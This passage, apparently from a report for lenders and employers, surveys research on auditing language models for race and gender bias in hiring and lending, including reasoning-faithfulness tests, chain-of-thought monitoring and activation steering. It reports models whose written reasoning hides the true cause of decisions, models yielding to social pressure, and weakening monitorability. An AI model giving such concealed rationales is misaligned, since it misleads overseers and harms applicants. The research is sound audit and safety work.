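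The evidence for a reversal between generations is also weaker than the number of models (14) suggests, because only GPT-3.5-turbo is from 2023, and it advanced nearly everybody. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result for a version of GPT-3.5 dated January 2024. The researchers asked models to rate candidates from 1 to 5, using 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and an interview transcript.

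They first compared how often GPT-3.5 gave each group a high rating. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants when only a 5 counted as a pass, but less often when a 4 was enough. Neither result showed whether the model was biased, because the groups may have differed in qualifications and the estimates were imprecise.

The researchers made eight matched versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and titles. To check that the models recognized these changes, they asked them to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases over 90% of the answers matched the intended identity. The models rated women and minority candidates moderately higher than men and White candidates. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues,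 2025), reports the same pattern. Its supplement, which covers 11 models, reports differences in hiring rates of a few percentage points.

The pattern held for GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, replaced the Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, or told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines. They did not repeat these checks on the other models. The difference from Gao and colleagues' GPT-3.5 result could come from the update to the model, the type of job, or the use of ratings instead of yes-or-no answers.

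Other audits also reached conflicting results. *What's in a Name?* (2024) found that models' advice disadvantaged names associated with women and racial minorities across 42 prompt templates, and names associated with Black women fared worst. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, suspected that much of this disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question. They added names to otherwise identical profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons survived correction, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), and the choice between asking for a rating and a ranking affected results about as much as the names did.

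The wording of the job advertisement can reverse the direction of bias. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language gave non-White candidates an advantage, and language about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage. An employer that audits its screening model with one style of advertisement has little reason to expect the result to hold for another.

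Auditors also have to decide how to convey race. Tripathy and Buckmann use names in their 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, while Agarwal and colleagues use neighbourhoods in theirs. Agarwal and colleagues point out that earlier mortgage audits stated race explicitly in the prompt, though real applications may not. Vohra and Ravikiran cite evidence that models give more favourable responses to an explicit label than to the same information conveyed indirectly. A lender should therefore vary the cues to race that its own prompt already contains. If the prompt includes names and postcodes but no field for race, an audit that adds such a field tests a different system from the one the lender uses.

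### Searching for attributes nobody listed

If a lender removes names before the model sees the files, a test that swaps names will find no effect. Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues made little difference to the groups' relative pass rates. A simple classifier could still predict race and gender from the remaining text, perhaps because of dialect or a job held mostly by women. The model could therefore still have been responding to group membership, but a matched-application test could not have detected this because the clues it varies had been removed.

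Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automate the choice of which attributes to vary, searching for those that change a model's decisions but are not cited as justification in its written reasoning. The method needs no access to activations. They ran it on seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The tasks were to screen 1,336 résumés for a software job and to decide 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications.

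The procedure first sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each. A separate language model reads these 30 and proposes attributes that might sway a biased reader. It does not receive the tested model's answers, so its proposals cannot simply follow chance patterns in those answers. Another model then writes two versions of each application, one with a proposed attribute and one without it or with its opposite.

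Another model checks that nothing else important has changed. This check removed 235 of 556 attributes. For example, longer résumés also contained more achievements. In the hiring task, the versions meant to make a candidate look older also gave the candidate more experience, and the checker rejected every pair it sampled. This is a serious gap in coverage for an employer because age is a protected attribute.

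The tested model then decides on both versions of 200 applications, and the sample doubles at each stage. Researchers drop an attribute if it appears as a stated reason in more than 30% of the model's ordinary answers, or in more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. They also drop it if the results so far leave less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Testing can also stop early when the results show a significant effect, but the evidence has to be much stronger in the first stages than in the last, because checking the data repeatedly raises the risk of a false positive.

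Testing many attributes requires a much stricter significance threshold. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the loan task, 84 attributes remained after the first filter. At the 5% level, about four of them would look significant by chance even if none mattered. Dividing 0.05 by 84 to correct for this gives a threshold of about 0.0006. The 2-point gap in the worked example, with p at 0.02, would not meet it. The stricter threshold also makes small gaps harder to detect. With 1,600 pairs, a fifth of which flip, an auditor testing one attribute at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 3.1 points. At a threshold of 0.001, the gap must be 4.6 points to have the same chance of being detected.

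Across all models and tasks, the search found 52 biases of 1.5 to 6 points. They overlap, since the hiring task alone tested gender in six ways. Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. The paper's 95% confidence intervals include zero for 17 of the 52, but they come from a formula for two independent samples. That formula ignores the pairing, so it makes the estimates look less precise than they are.

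In one pair of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In another pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. The model rejected his application for suspected fraud when he was described as Caucasian, but approved it, citing his strong income, when he was described as African American.

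Some of the biases involve traits that would not be on a standard list of protected attributes. Both Gemma models approved more loans when applicants wrote formally, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, and when their English had no mistakes, by 3.5 and 4.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash also favoured faultless English. This preference would mostly disadvantage applicants who learned English as adults. QwQ-32B selected candidates who spoke Spanish 4 points more often for a job that did not require Spanish.

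The list leaves out many larger effects because it covers only attributes that the reasoning seldom mentions. English proficiency shifted hiring decisions by 21.5 points, but the filter removed it because 79% of the model's responses cited it. The filter suits a study of hidden influences, but a fairness auditor should also keep the results it removes, since rejecting people for their religion is no more acceptable when religion is a stated reason. Grok 4.1 Fast had few biases on the final list partly because its responses often mention race, sometimes only to call it irrelevant, and the filter can count such remarks as reasons for the decision.

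To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or reject loan applicants on the basis of 20 attributes. The search found 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to conceal, each in the right direction, and correctly filtered out all 40 that it was told to state openly. However, the secret instructions required the model always to approve one kind of applicant and always to reject the other, so this result is little evidence of whether the search would detect a bias of 2 points. In five repeated runs on Gemma 3 12B, the search found a gender bias every time but a bias towards ethnic minorities only twice. If a single run does not find a bias on some attribute, a lender therefore has only weak evidence that there is none.

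The search can test only the attributes that the first model proposes, but lenders can add their own. Someone who knows local applicants may well think of clues that a general-purpose model does not. The hiring results come from one job description, and Arcuschin and colleagues say they do not know whether the preference for women would hold in hiring nurses or chief executives.

### How many queries an audit needs

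For a single attribute, the standard sample-size formula for McNemar's test gives a rough answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the 5% level, an auditor needs about

n = 7.85 × (share of pairs that flip) / gap²

Detecting a gap of 2 points when 7% of pairs flip, as in the worked example, takes about 1,400 pairs. Detecting GPT-4o-mini's gap of 0.61 points in the hiring audit, where 3.8% of pairs flipped, would take about 8,000. Halving the gap quadruples the number of pairs needed, so ruling out small biases takes many pairs.

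Searching for unknown attributes costs more. Arcuschin and colleagues spent $5,043 on their experiments, about $97 per bias found, and estimate that early stopping saved a third of the cost. For 1,000 applications and 100 attributes, they expect preparation to cost $80 to $200 and each model tested to add $10 to $350. Most lenders could afford this, though the provider's query limits may constrain an outside auditor before cost does.

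Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, reduce the number of queries by choosing each batch of texts for the information it will add. They measure whether a model ranks cases less accurately for one group than for another, which is different from comparing decisions on matched pairs. Accuracy here is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. After each batch, the auditor trains two small models to reproduce the audited model's scores so far, within a set tolerance. One makes the accuracy gap between groups as large as possible, and the other makes it as small as possible. The next batch consists of the texts on which the two disagree most, because the audited model's scores on those texts should narrow the range of possible gaps fastest.

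On a set of online comments, this method needed 144 queries on average to reduce the error to 0.02, while ordinary sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. When GPT-4.1-mini identified people's professions from their biographies, the method needed 340 queries and ordinary sampling needed 1,748. The size of the first saving is uncertain, because the 95% interval for ordinary sampling runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. The researchers had also planted a large gap of 0.14 in that test. The real gap in the biographies test was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap. If the auditor can accept an error of 0.05, the saving on biographies is smaller, with 148 queries needed instead of 212.

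The method also requires a pool of texts with correct answers and group labels, about 50,000 texts in each experiment. A lender knows the correct answer only for loans it has made and often does not know applicants' race, so labels may cost it more than queries.

An auditor can check an individual decision with just two queries. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, scores the original file, then scores it again with the protected attributes and their known proxies set to those of the favoured group. On a census dataset, sending the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts to human reviewers would have caught 55% of the candidates whom those attributes harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers selected files by group. Barach tested this on tabular data, not language models. Changing every clue to a protected attribute is much harder in a letter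 than in a table. The test also misses proxies that nobody listed.

### From a gap to its cause

A name can suggest religion, age or social class as well as race, so matched pairs can show that names change a model's decisions without showing which of these the model responded to. More matched applications can sometimes narrow this down. Arcuschin and colleagues followed up the preference for Spanish speakers by adding fluency in French, German or Mandarin to the same résumés, with 200 pairs for each language and model. Spanish raised selection rates by 3.5 to 5 points in all four models tested, while French and German changed them by between −2.5 and +2 points. Mandarin helped clearly in only one model. This suggests that the models responded partly to the ethnicity that Spanish implies, not just to a useful skill, though none of the effects survived the full correction.

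It is harder to explain why so many recent models favour women and minorities. Gao and colleagues, Gaebler and colleagues, and Arcuschin and colleagues all suggest that training meant to remove older biases went too far, but none of them has direct evidence. Their data would look much the same if the preference came from the original training text, or from a tendency to give encouraging answers about people described as disadvantaged. Arcuschin and colleagues propose comparing a model before and after the later training. Researchers can do that with open-weight models whose developers release both versions, but a lender that rents a closed model usually gets only the finished one.

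## Experiments on whether written reasoning reveals the causes of a decision

Comparing matched applications can reveal a gap in decisions without showing its cause, and a model's written reasoning can mislead people who look for the cause there. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a pair of loan files that differed only in the applicant's religion. The model's explanations conflicted, but each was sensible on its own, so an officer who saw only one file would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

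*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which reasoning can misrepresent what a model computed. The model may settle on an answer as soon as it reads the prompt, then write a justification. It may need the extra tokens to compute its answer, even though the words reveal little about that computation. Or it may encode information in word choice or word order that an ordinary reader cannot see. No single test detects all three. After-the-fact justification is probably the lender's main problem, because a loan recommendation seldom needs much computation.

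### Planting a cue

To test for after-the-fact justification, researchers add something to the prompt that changes the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, gives a careful recipe. The researchers take questions that a model answers correctly, add a hint towards a wrong answer, and keep only the cases where the model switches to that wrong answer. Another model then reads the reasoning and judges whether it openly credits the hint. The score is

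acknowledgement rate = switched cases whose reasoning credits the hint / all switched cases

The lender's auditor could take 1,000 applications that the model approves and add the line "the branch manager would turn this one down" to each. Suppose the model now denies 120 of them, and its reasoning gives the manager's view as a reason in 30. The reasoning then reveals the manager's influence in 30/120, or 25%, of the changed decisions. In the other 90 files, the officer reads about debt or savings but not about the manager's influence.

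The rate is harder to interpret when the decision is yes or no. *CRoS* uses open-ended questions so that a model will rarely give the hinted answer by chance, but the lender's model has only two possible answers. If 40 of the 1,000 approvals turn into denials when the auditor reruns the unchanged files, the manager's line caused only about 80 of the 120 denials. The rate could then be as high as 30/80, or about 38%. The auditor therefore needs a repeat run without the cue.

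In an early version of this test, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose A on new questions where it was wrong, and they gave explanations that supported A without mentioning the pattern. On questions about social stereotypes, the models often justified a stereotyped answer without mentioning the characteristic that influenced it.

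Those models wrote out steps only because the prompt asked for them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length before answering. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both mentioned them less often on the harder of two sets of questions.

Some newer figures are much higher. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models.

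| Where the model mentioned the hint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in 88% of cases, but the final answer did so in only 33%. The 88% isn't directly comparable with the 25% from a year earlier, because the models and hints were different and the 2026 study searched for keywords. A keyword search can't distinguish "the manager's view settles it" from "I will ignore the manager's view". In *Lie to Me* (2026), a Sonnet model acting as judge put the overall rate at 69.7%, while a method based partly on text patterns put it at 82.6%. For sycophancy hints, which test whether a model gives in to a user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. The study also found that models acknowledged social pressure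 less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. The branch manager's remark is a form of social pressure, so the lender should expect a rate below the headline figures.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports results on a more recent commercial model. In some of its tests, a second model read only Astra's reasoning and judged whether a planted change had influenced the answer. The score rewards catching real influence and avoiding false alarms. Averaged over these and other monitoring tests, Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. In one set of health questions, the planted change was a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning, even when long, gave a rationale that appeared independent of it. Astra's final answers did mention the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so an auditor should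 check both the reasoning and the final answer.

None of these rates applies directly to race or sex. A planted hint is usually a conspicuous sentence, whereas a surname appears in every file and nothing in particular prompts the model to mention it. In the audit by Arcuschin and colleagues, models often cited English proficiency but seldom religion.

### Editing or cutting the reasoning

Other experiments keep the prompt the same and change the written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately, inserted mistakes, or reworded it. If the answer stays the same despite all these changes, the reasoning probably did not produce it. The results varied with the task and the size of the model, and larger models often depended less on their written reasoning.

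Suppose the lender's model denies 200 applications after writing out its reasoning, and still denies 195 of them when the auditor removes the reasoning step. For those 195, the model didn't need the written reasoning that the loan officer reads to reach the same decision. That reasoning may still be accurate. If the model's activations encode a high debt ratio and this leads to the denial, then "the debt ratio is too high" is a correct explanation, even if the model would have denied the loan without writing it.

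The results of editing a figure are harder to interpret. If the auditor changes 46% to 26% in the reasoning and the model still denies the loan, it may have ignored its own text or gone back to the correct figure in the application. If the denial becomes an approval, the text affects the decision but may still leave out the original cause. In the pair that differed by religion, the applicant's religion may have led Claude Sonnet 4 to write more harshly about debt, and that wording may have led to the denial. In that case, the model would pass an editing test but fail a cue test. An auditor looking for discrimination should therefore rely on cues or matched applications, and use edits to find out whether the model needs its written steps.

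These edits also require access that many lenders lack. The auditor has to see the reasoning exactly as the model wrote it and be able to give the model an altered version. This is straightforward with an open-weight model but impossible when the provider returns only a summary.

### When a task needs written steps

Emmons and colleagues (2025) defend the monitoring of written reasoning in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) summarise the argument as distinguishing reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that computes one. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it must produce a token. On a long problem, it has to write down intermediate results and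 read them back, and a monitor can read them too. Emmons and colleagues hold that, for catching misbehaviour as it happens, what matters is whether a monitor detects it, and this does not require every sentence to match the internal computation.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations, takes a similar position. It accepts that monitors will miss some misbehaviour but recommends investing in them alongside other safety methods. It also warns that the opportunity to monitor reasoning may be fragile. OpenAI's results for Astra support the main claim. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and they generally did better as the reasoning grew longer.

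Readers can still misjudge a model's reasoning when they have it in front of them. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models 59 analyses of possible security flaws in code, along with the code and the correct answers. The jury had to grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Its accuracy was 42%, lower than the 53% it would have scored by grading every analysis as correct. Across analyses by three different models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. Two human experts agreed with each other moderately well on the first set, so the analyses were not too ambiguous to grade. In a separate experiment with hints that appealed to authority, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but so did a rule that used only the final answer, so the monitor's success is not evidence that the reasoning helped.

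A model probably doesn't need written steps to make a short screening decision. The lender's prompt contains a few figures and some facts about a neighbourhood, and Tripathy and Buckmann obtained mortgage decisions as a single letter, with no written reasoning. Newer models can also do far more without written steps. In tests that OpenAI includes in the Astra card, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the difficulty, in minutes, at which a model that writes no steps fails half of competition maths problems. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Even so, comparing a debt ratio with a threshold is much easier than a half-hour maths problem. Reconciling three years of a self-employed applicant's accounts could need written steps, and those steps may well contain the calculation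 that decided the case.

Models' written reasoning has mostly become less informative in 2026. In March, OpenAI still described it as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. By September, OpenAI reported that Astra wrote shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often wrote almost none. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicted that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's own tests that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

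The decline may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. It improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded. But applying this remedy requires the ability to train the model, which a lender renting a closed one doesn't have. Measurements also go out of date quickly, so a lender needs results for the exact version it uses. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, ten weeks after the Astra card.

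### Different explanations for the same decision

Two applicants can receive the same decision but very different explanations for it. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five models a decision already made, such as a rejected credit application, and asked them only to explain it. The 80 templates covered hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each had two versions that differed only in a demographic attribute, usually conveyed by a name, which gave 400 pairs across the five models. Because the prompt fixed the decision, the experiment tests how models write about people, not why they would approve or deny anyone.

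Veldanda reports statistically significant differences on all eight measures, which include length, tone, hedging and reading level. This result means little because the test checks whether the absolute difference within each pair is typically above zero. Two explanations rarely have exactly the same length, so almost any pair would count as a disparity, even if both were written for people from the same group. The study has no same-group pairs to show how much variation to expect.

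Signed differences are more useful because random variation tends to cancel out. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men. Muslim applicants received about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than Christian applicants. For racial minorities, the average difference in length was a nonsignificant 2 words. Veldanda tabulates 25 such comparisons, of which four are significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about one. The results on religion come from only eight templates, so they need confirming in a larger test.

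The two explanations in a pair differed in length by an average of 74 words for Qwen3 32B and 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. Some of this could be an artefact of the set-up. Each response had a limit of 512 tokens, and Veldanda removed any preliminary reasoning before counting words. If the limit included that reasoning, long reasoning would have left little room for the explanation.

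Veldanda also told the two models with the largest disparities to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length or tone. A fixed format might do more, because the lender's nine standard reason codes leave no room for a curt or generous tone. The model could still choose "other" more often for one group, but an auditor can measure this by matching applications and comparing the codes on the denials. Veldanda offers the method as preparation for EU enforcement beginning in August 2026, but that date is no longer current.

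### What the lender can keep on file

The reasoning a lender sees may not be the text the model produced. Li and colleagues distinguish raw reasoning from a summary that a provider releases in its place, and both from the explanation shown to a user. A summary can remove expressions of doubt, reversals and self-corrections, and make the argument look more coherent than it was. If the raw text contains "income 5,200, possibly monthly, will treat as annual" but the summary reads "income too low for this loan", an engineer checking whether monthly income was treated as annual has lost the one remark that would have revealed the mistake.

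According to their 2025 developer documentation, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave customers summaries of their newest models' reasoning rather than the raw text. Davies and Bearman give two reasons for withholding the raw text: competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Some outsiders do get access, though an ordinary lender is unlikely to qualify. Developers shared raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for a pilot risk assessment, and Google DeepMind has said that it may grant access for specific assurance purposes.

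When AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks through OpenAI's user interface for developers, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. The rate may be quite different for loan recommendations, which are much shorter, but a lender that plans to rely on summaries should first count how many it receives.

A lender that runs an open-weight model can store the raw reasoning for every application. The results in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* suggest that this is worth doing. In 55% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, the model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning, so a record of the final answers alone would have omitted that evidence.

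For each application, the audit record should contain the exact prompt, the model version, the decision and, where available, the answer scores. It should also state whether the stored reasoning is raw, a summary or absent, and whether the model wrote it before or after the decision. An auditor can then test the stated reason by changing that factor and rerunning the application. The provider's published tests are a poor substitute. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and a score for raw reasoning would not cover the summary that the lender receives. The auditor can rerun applications to test stored explanations only until the provider withdraws the model version.

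## Experiments that measure and edit race and gender inside the model

A lender that runs an open-weight model can examine its activations instead of relying only on what the model writes about its decisions. The benefit is easiest to see in a model that already passes a matched-application test. Tripathy and Buckmann studied such a model in a preliminary draft from May 2026. Both work at the Bank of England, but the paper gives their own views, not the Bank's.

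### Equal approvals and different activations

The researchers wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications for Gemma-3-12B-IT. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score band, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black name. The names came from two lists of 15, one for each race.

The model approved 27.27% of the White-named applications and 27.13% of the Black-named ones. It approved only the White-named applicant in 12 of the 1,500 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 10. This difference isn't significant (McNemar's test with continuity correction, p = 0.83), and the decision margins didn't differ significantly either. Because so few pairs received different decisions, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.9 percentage points, so a large bias on this prompt is unlikely.

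An audit of outputs alone would stop there, but Tripathy and Buckmann also computed the mean difference vector between the two groups' activations at each layer. The vector's length grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies a racial signal through its layers, learns to ignore it, and finally suppresses it as a kind of fail-safe.

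Their other measurements make both the growth and the fall less striking. The difference vector was about 1% of the size of an application's activation at both layer 24 and layer 46, so much of its growth between those layers comes from Gemma-3's activations getting larger in general. If the last layer removed the racial difference and kept everything else, the two activations in a pair would point in more similar directions there, but their directions were slightly less similar than before. The software library that the researchers used normally rescales the last layer's activations before returning them, which could explain most of the fall.

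They repeated the measurement with pairs of names from the same group to check that the difference was related to race. The mean difference was much smaller, even relative to the size of the activations. This is useful evidence, but its strength depends on how they formed the pairs. If they drew both names at random from one list, the differences would mostly cancel out in the average, whatever the names were. A stricter control would split one group's names into two fixed lists and compare those.

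### Steering approvals into denials

To test whether this difference can affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann steered the model in both directions by adding the difference vector, multiplied by a strength of 5 to 40, at one layer. They used 100 pairs of applications. Before steering, the model had approved 32 of the applications with White names and 31 of those with Black names.

Pushing the 32 approved White-named applicants towards the Black average at layers 18 to 24, with strength 40, turned nearly all of the approvals into denials. The same push in early or late layers did little. Pushing denied Black-named applicants towards the White average reversed far fewer decisions. The researchers call this a one-directional latent bias and point out that nobody could infer it from the approval rates.

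The difference in reversal rates could have a simpler cause. The model denied almost three quarters of all applications, and some of those denials were probably not close. If steering shifts every margin by 2 toward the opposite decision, an approved applicant with a margin of 1.5 loses the loan, while a denied applicant with a margin of −5 stays denied. Changes in the margin would measure asymmetry better than counts of reversals.

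Two other open-weight models also treated the matched applicants alike and had a growing internal difference. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, steering again reversed decisions, but it worked best on Black-named applicants and in later layers, the opposite of Gemma-3 on both counts. If the vectors carried a stereotype about race and credit that all models learn from similar text, we would expect the same direction in both models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering at the sensitive layers reduced the combined probability of the two permitted answers to less than half. The model was no longer really answering the question, so the test can't show whether Llama resists steering.

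The researchers also tested whether the large late-layer differences were noise by adding vectors from layers 40 to 46 at layer 24, where the model is sensitive. The layer-46 vector reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10. Late-layer vectors are much longer, so a lower strength can still make a larger change. If layer 24's vector had a length of 100, a strength of 40 would add 4,000, while the layer-46 vector, with a length of about 1,200, would add 12,000 at a strength of 10. The result suggests that the late vectors still point in a direction that matters at layer 24. The natural comparison would be an unrelated vector of the same length.

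### Ordinary use or only under intervention

In these experiments, a steering strength of 1 equals the average change in the activation when an applicant's name changes from a White one to a Black one. The lowest strength tested was 5. The difference vector is about 1% as large as the activation, so steering at strength 40 adds a vector about 40% as large as the activation.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how much this matters, using grammar and translation tasks rather than race. They steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate from English to Spanish. The steering vectors worked well on both tasks. As a reference, they replaced the activations at every remaining layer with those from a run with correct examples, which always produced the right answer.

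| Change to the activations | Effect in Qwen, as a share of the reference | Effect in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |
| Same vector, shrunk to the size of the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Natural activation copied in at one layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The full-strength vectors were 77 times the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times in Llama, so a strength of 40 is not unusual for steering research. At natural size, the same vectors had almost no effect. In Qwen, three other meaningful directions of equal length worked at least as well as the intended one, at 61% to 67% of the reference, while a random direction reached 18%. In Llama, only the intended direction had much effect, so how specific the response is to that direction can vary between models. A large push can also change an answer without reproducing anything the model does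 by itself. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests this may happen because a large shift gives later layers activations unlike any they handled in training.

In the last row of the table, copying in the natural activation at one layer had no effect, although the model plainly used the same information when it was present at every layer. A weak effect from editing one layer at natural strength is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores an attribute.

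Tripathy and Buckmann had already run a better test on Gemma-3 by changing the name in the prompt, which shifts the activations at every layer by the amount a name naturally does. This altered 22 of 1,500 decisions, and the changes were split almost evenly. The steering results show that later layers can respond to the direction, but not that it harmed any applicant on this prompt.

In the same paper, rewording the instructions or lightly retraining the model was enough to bring out a bias against Black-named applicants. This supports the authors' claim that passing one output test does not make a model safe to deploy. But the bias appeared in the approval rates as soon as they tested the altered system, so a lender that reran its matched applications after every change to the prompt or weights would also have caught it.

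Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators could ask vendors to show that injecting such vectors does not systematically change decisions. Such a rule would need to limit the strength of the injected vectors and require comparison with unrelated vectors of equal length. Otherwise, a model could fail merely because any large injected vector changes its decisions.

### Job details that bring a gap back

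Employers routinely add details about the company and the job to their prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined how such details affect models' hiring decisions. They took 111 real résumés from information technology and varied the names to suggest Black or White, male or female candidates. Each model screened the candidates and decided whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

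The gaps in interview rates were close to zero when the prompt contained nothing else. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and text about its culture from its careers page, and in some tests an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For Mistral Small 24B, details about Meta raised the racial gap from 2 points to 11. The same details produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when these models answered only yes or no.

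Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap. The gap returned when the prompt also demanded only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, the researchers had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. An employer could hardly have predicted this pattern from the wording of the prompts. Phrases in Meta's text about welcoming people from all backgrounds were a plausible cause, but the gap stayed about the same size after the researchers deleted them.

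The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender as a factor in the biased conditions. In a separate test, Claude 4 Sonnet, using its trained reasoning, selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision flipped on 63 résumés, and its reasoning mentioned the candidate's race or gender in none of them.

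Later work confirms that instructions do not reliably remove bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), which used Japanese prompts and Japanese-format résumés, found that five models favoured women even when told to disregard name and gender. The size of such gaps may have changed in newer models, however. Gao and colleagues found no clear racial gap in GPT-5.4-mini, which is newer than any model Karvonen and Marks tested.

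Earlier auditors attributed recent models' tendency to favour women and minorities to the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and fit human preferences, but they had no direct evidence. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) provide some direct evidence in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. Across 177 occupations, the instruction-trained models they tested selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical White candidates. The models selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

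Across ten models, the later training multiplied the advantages for women and Black candidates by about five and the disadvantage for disabled candidates by about two and a half, compared with versions of the same models from before that training. In Olmo-3-32B, an open model, it also shifted the activations in deep layers so that being a woman or Black counted more towards hiring, and being disabled counted slightly against it.

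This is good evidence that the later training matters, but some of the growth in demographic effects may have come from the models starting to respond to the profiles at all. Before that training, their decisions were almost random, and even qualifications had little influence. Afterward, qualifications had three to five times as much influence. This general change cannot explain why the training helped two groups and hurt the third. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reason lies in the training data, which mentioned disability less often than race or gender, especially in passages arguing for equal treatment. Their profiles also stated race, sex and disability outright, which most real applications do not.

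### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks changed the activations. Their method starts from two groups of texts, such as scenarios about Black and White people, and finds the average activation for each group at every layer. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction. They divide each coordinate of it by that coordinate's usual spread, so that a few very large numbers do not dominate, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction u. The midpoint between the groups along u is

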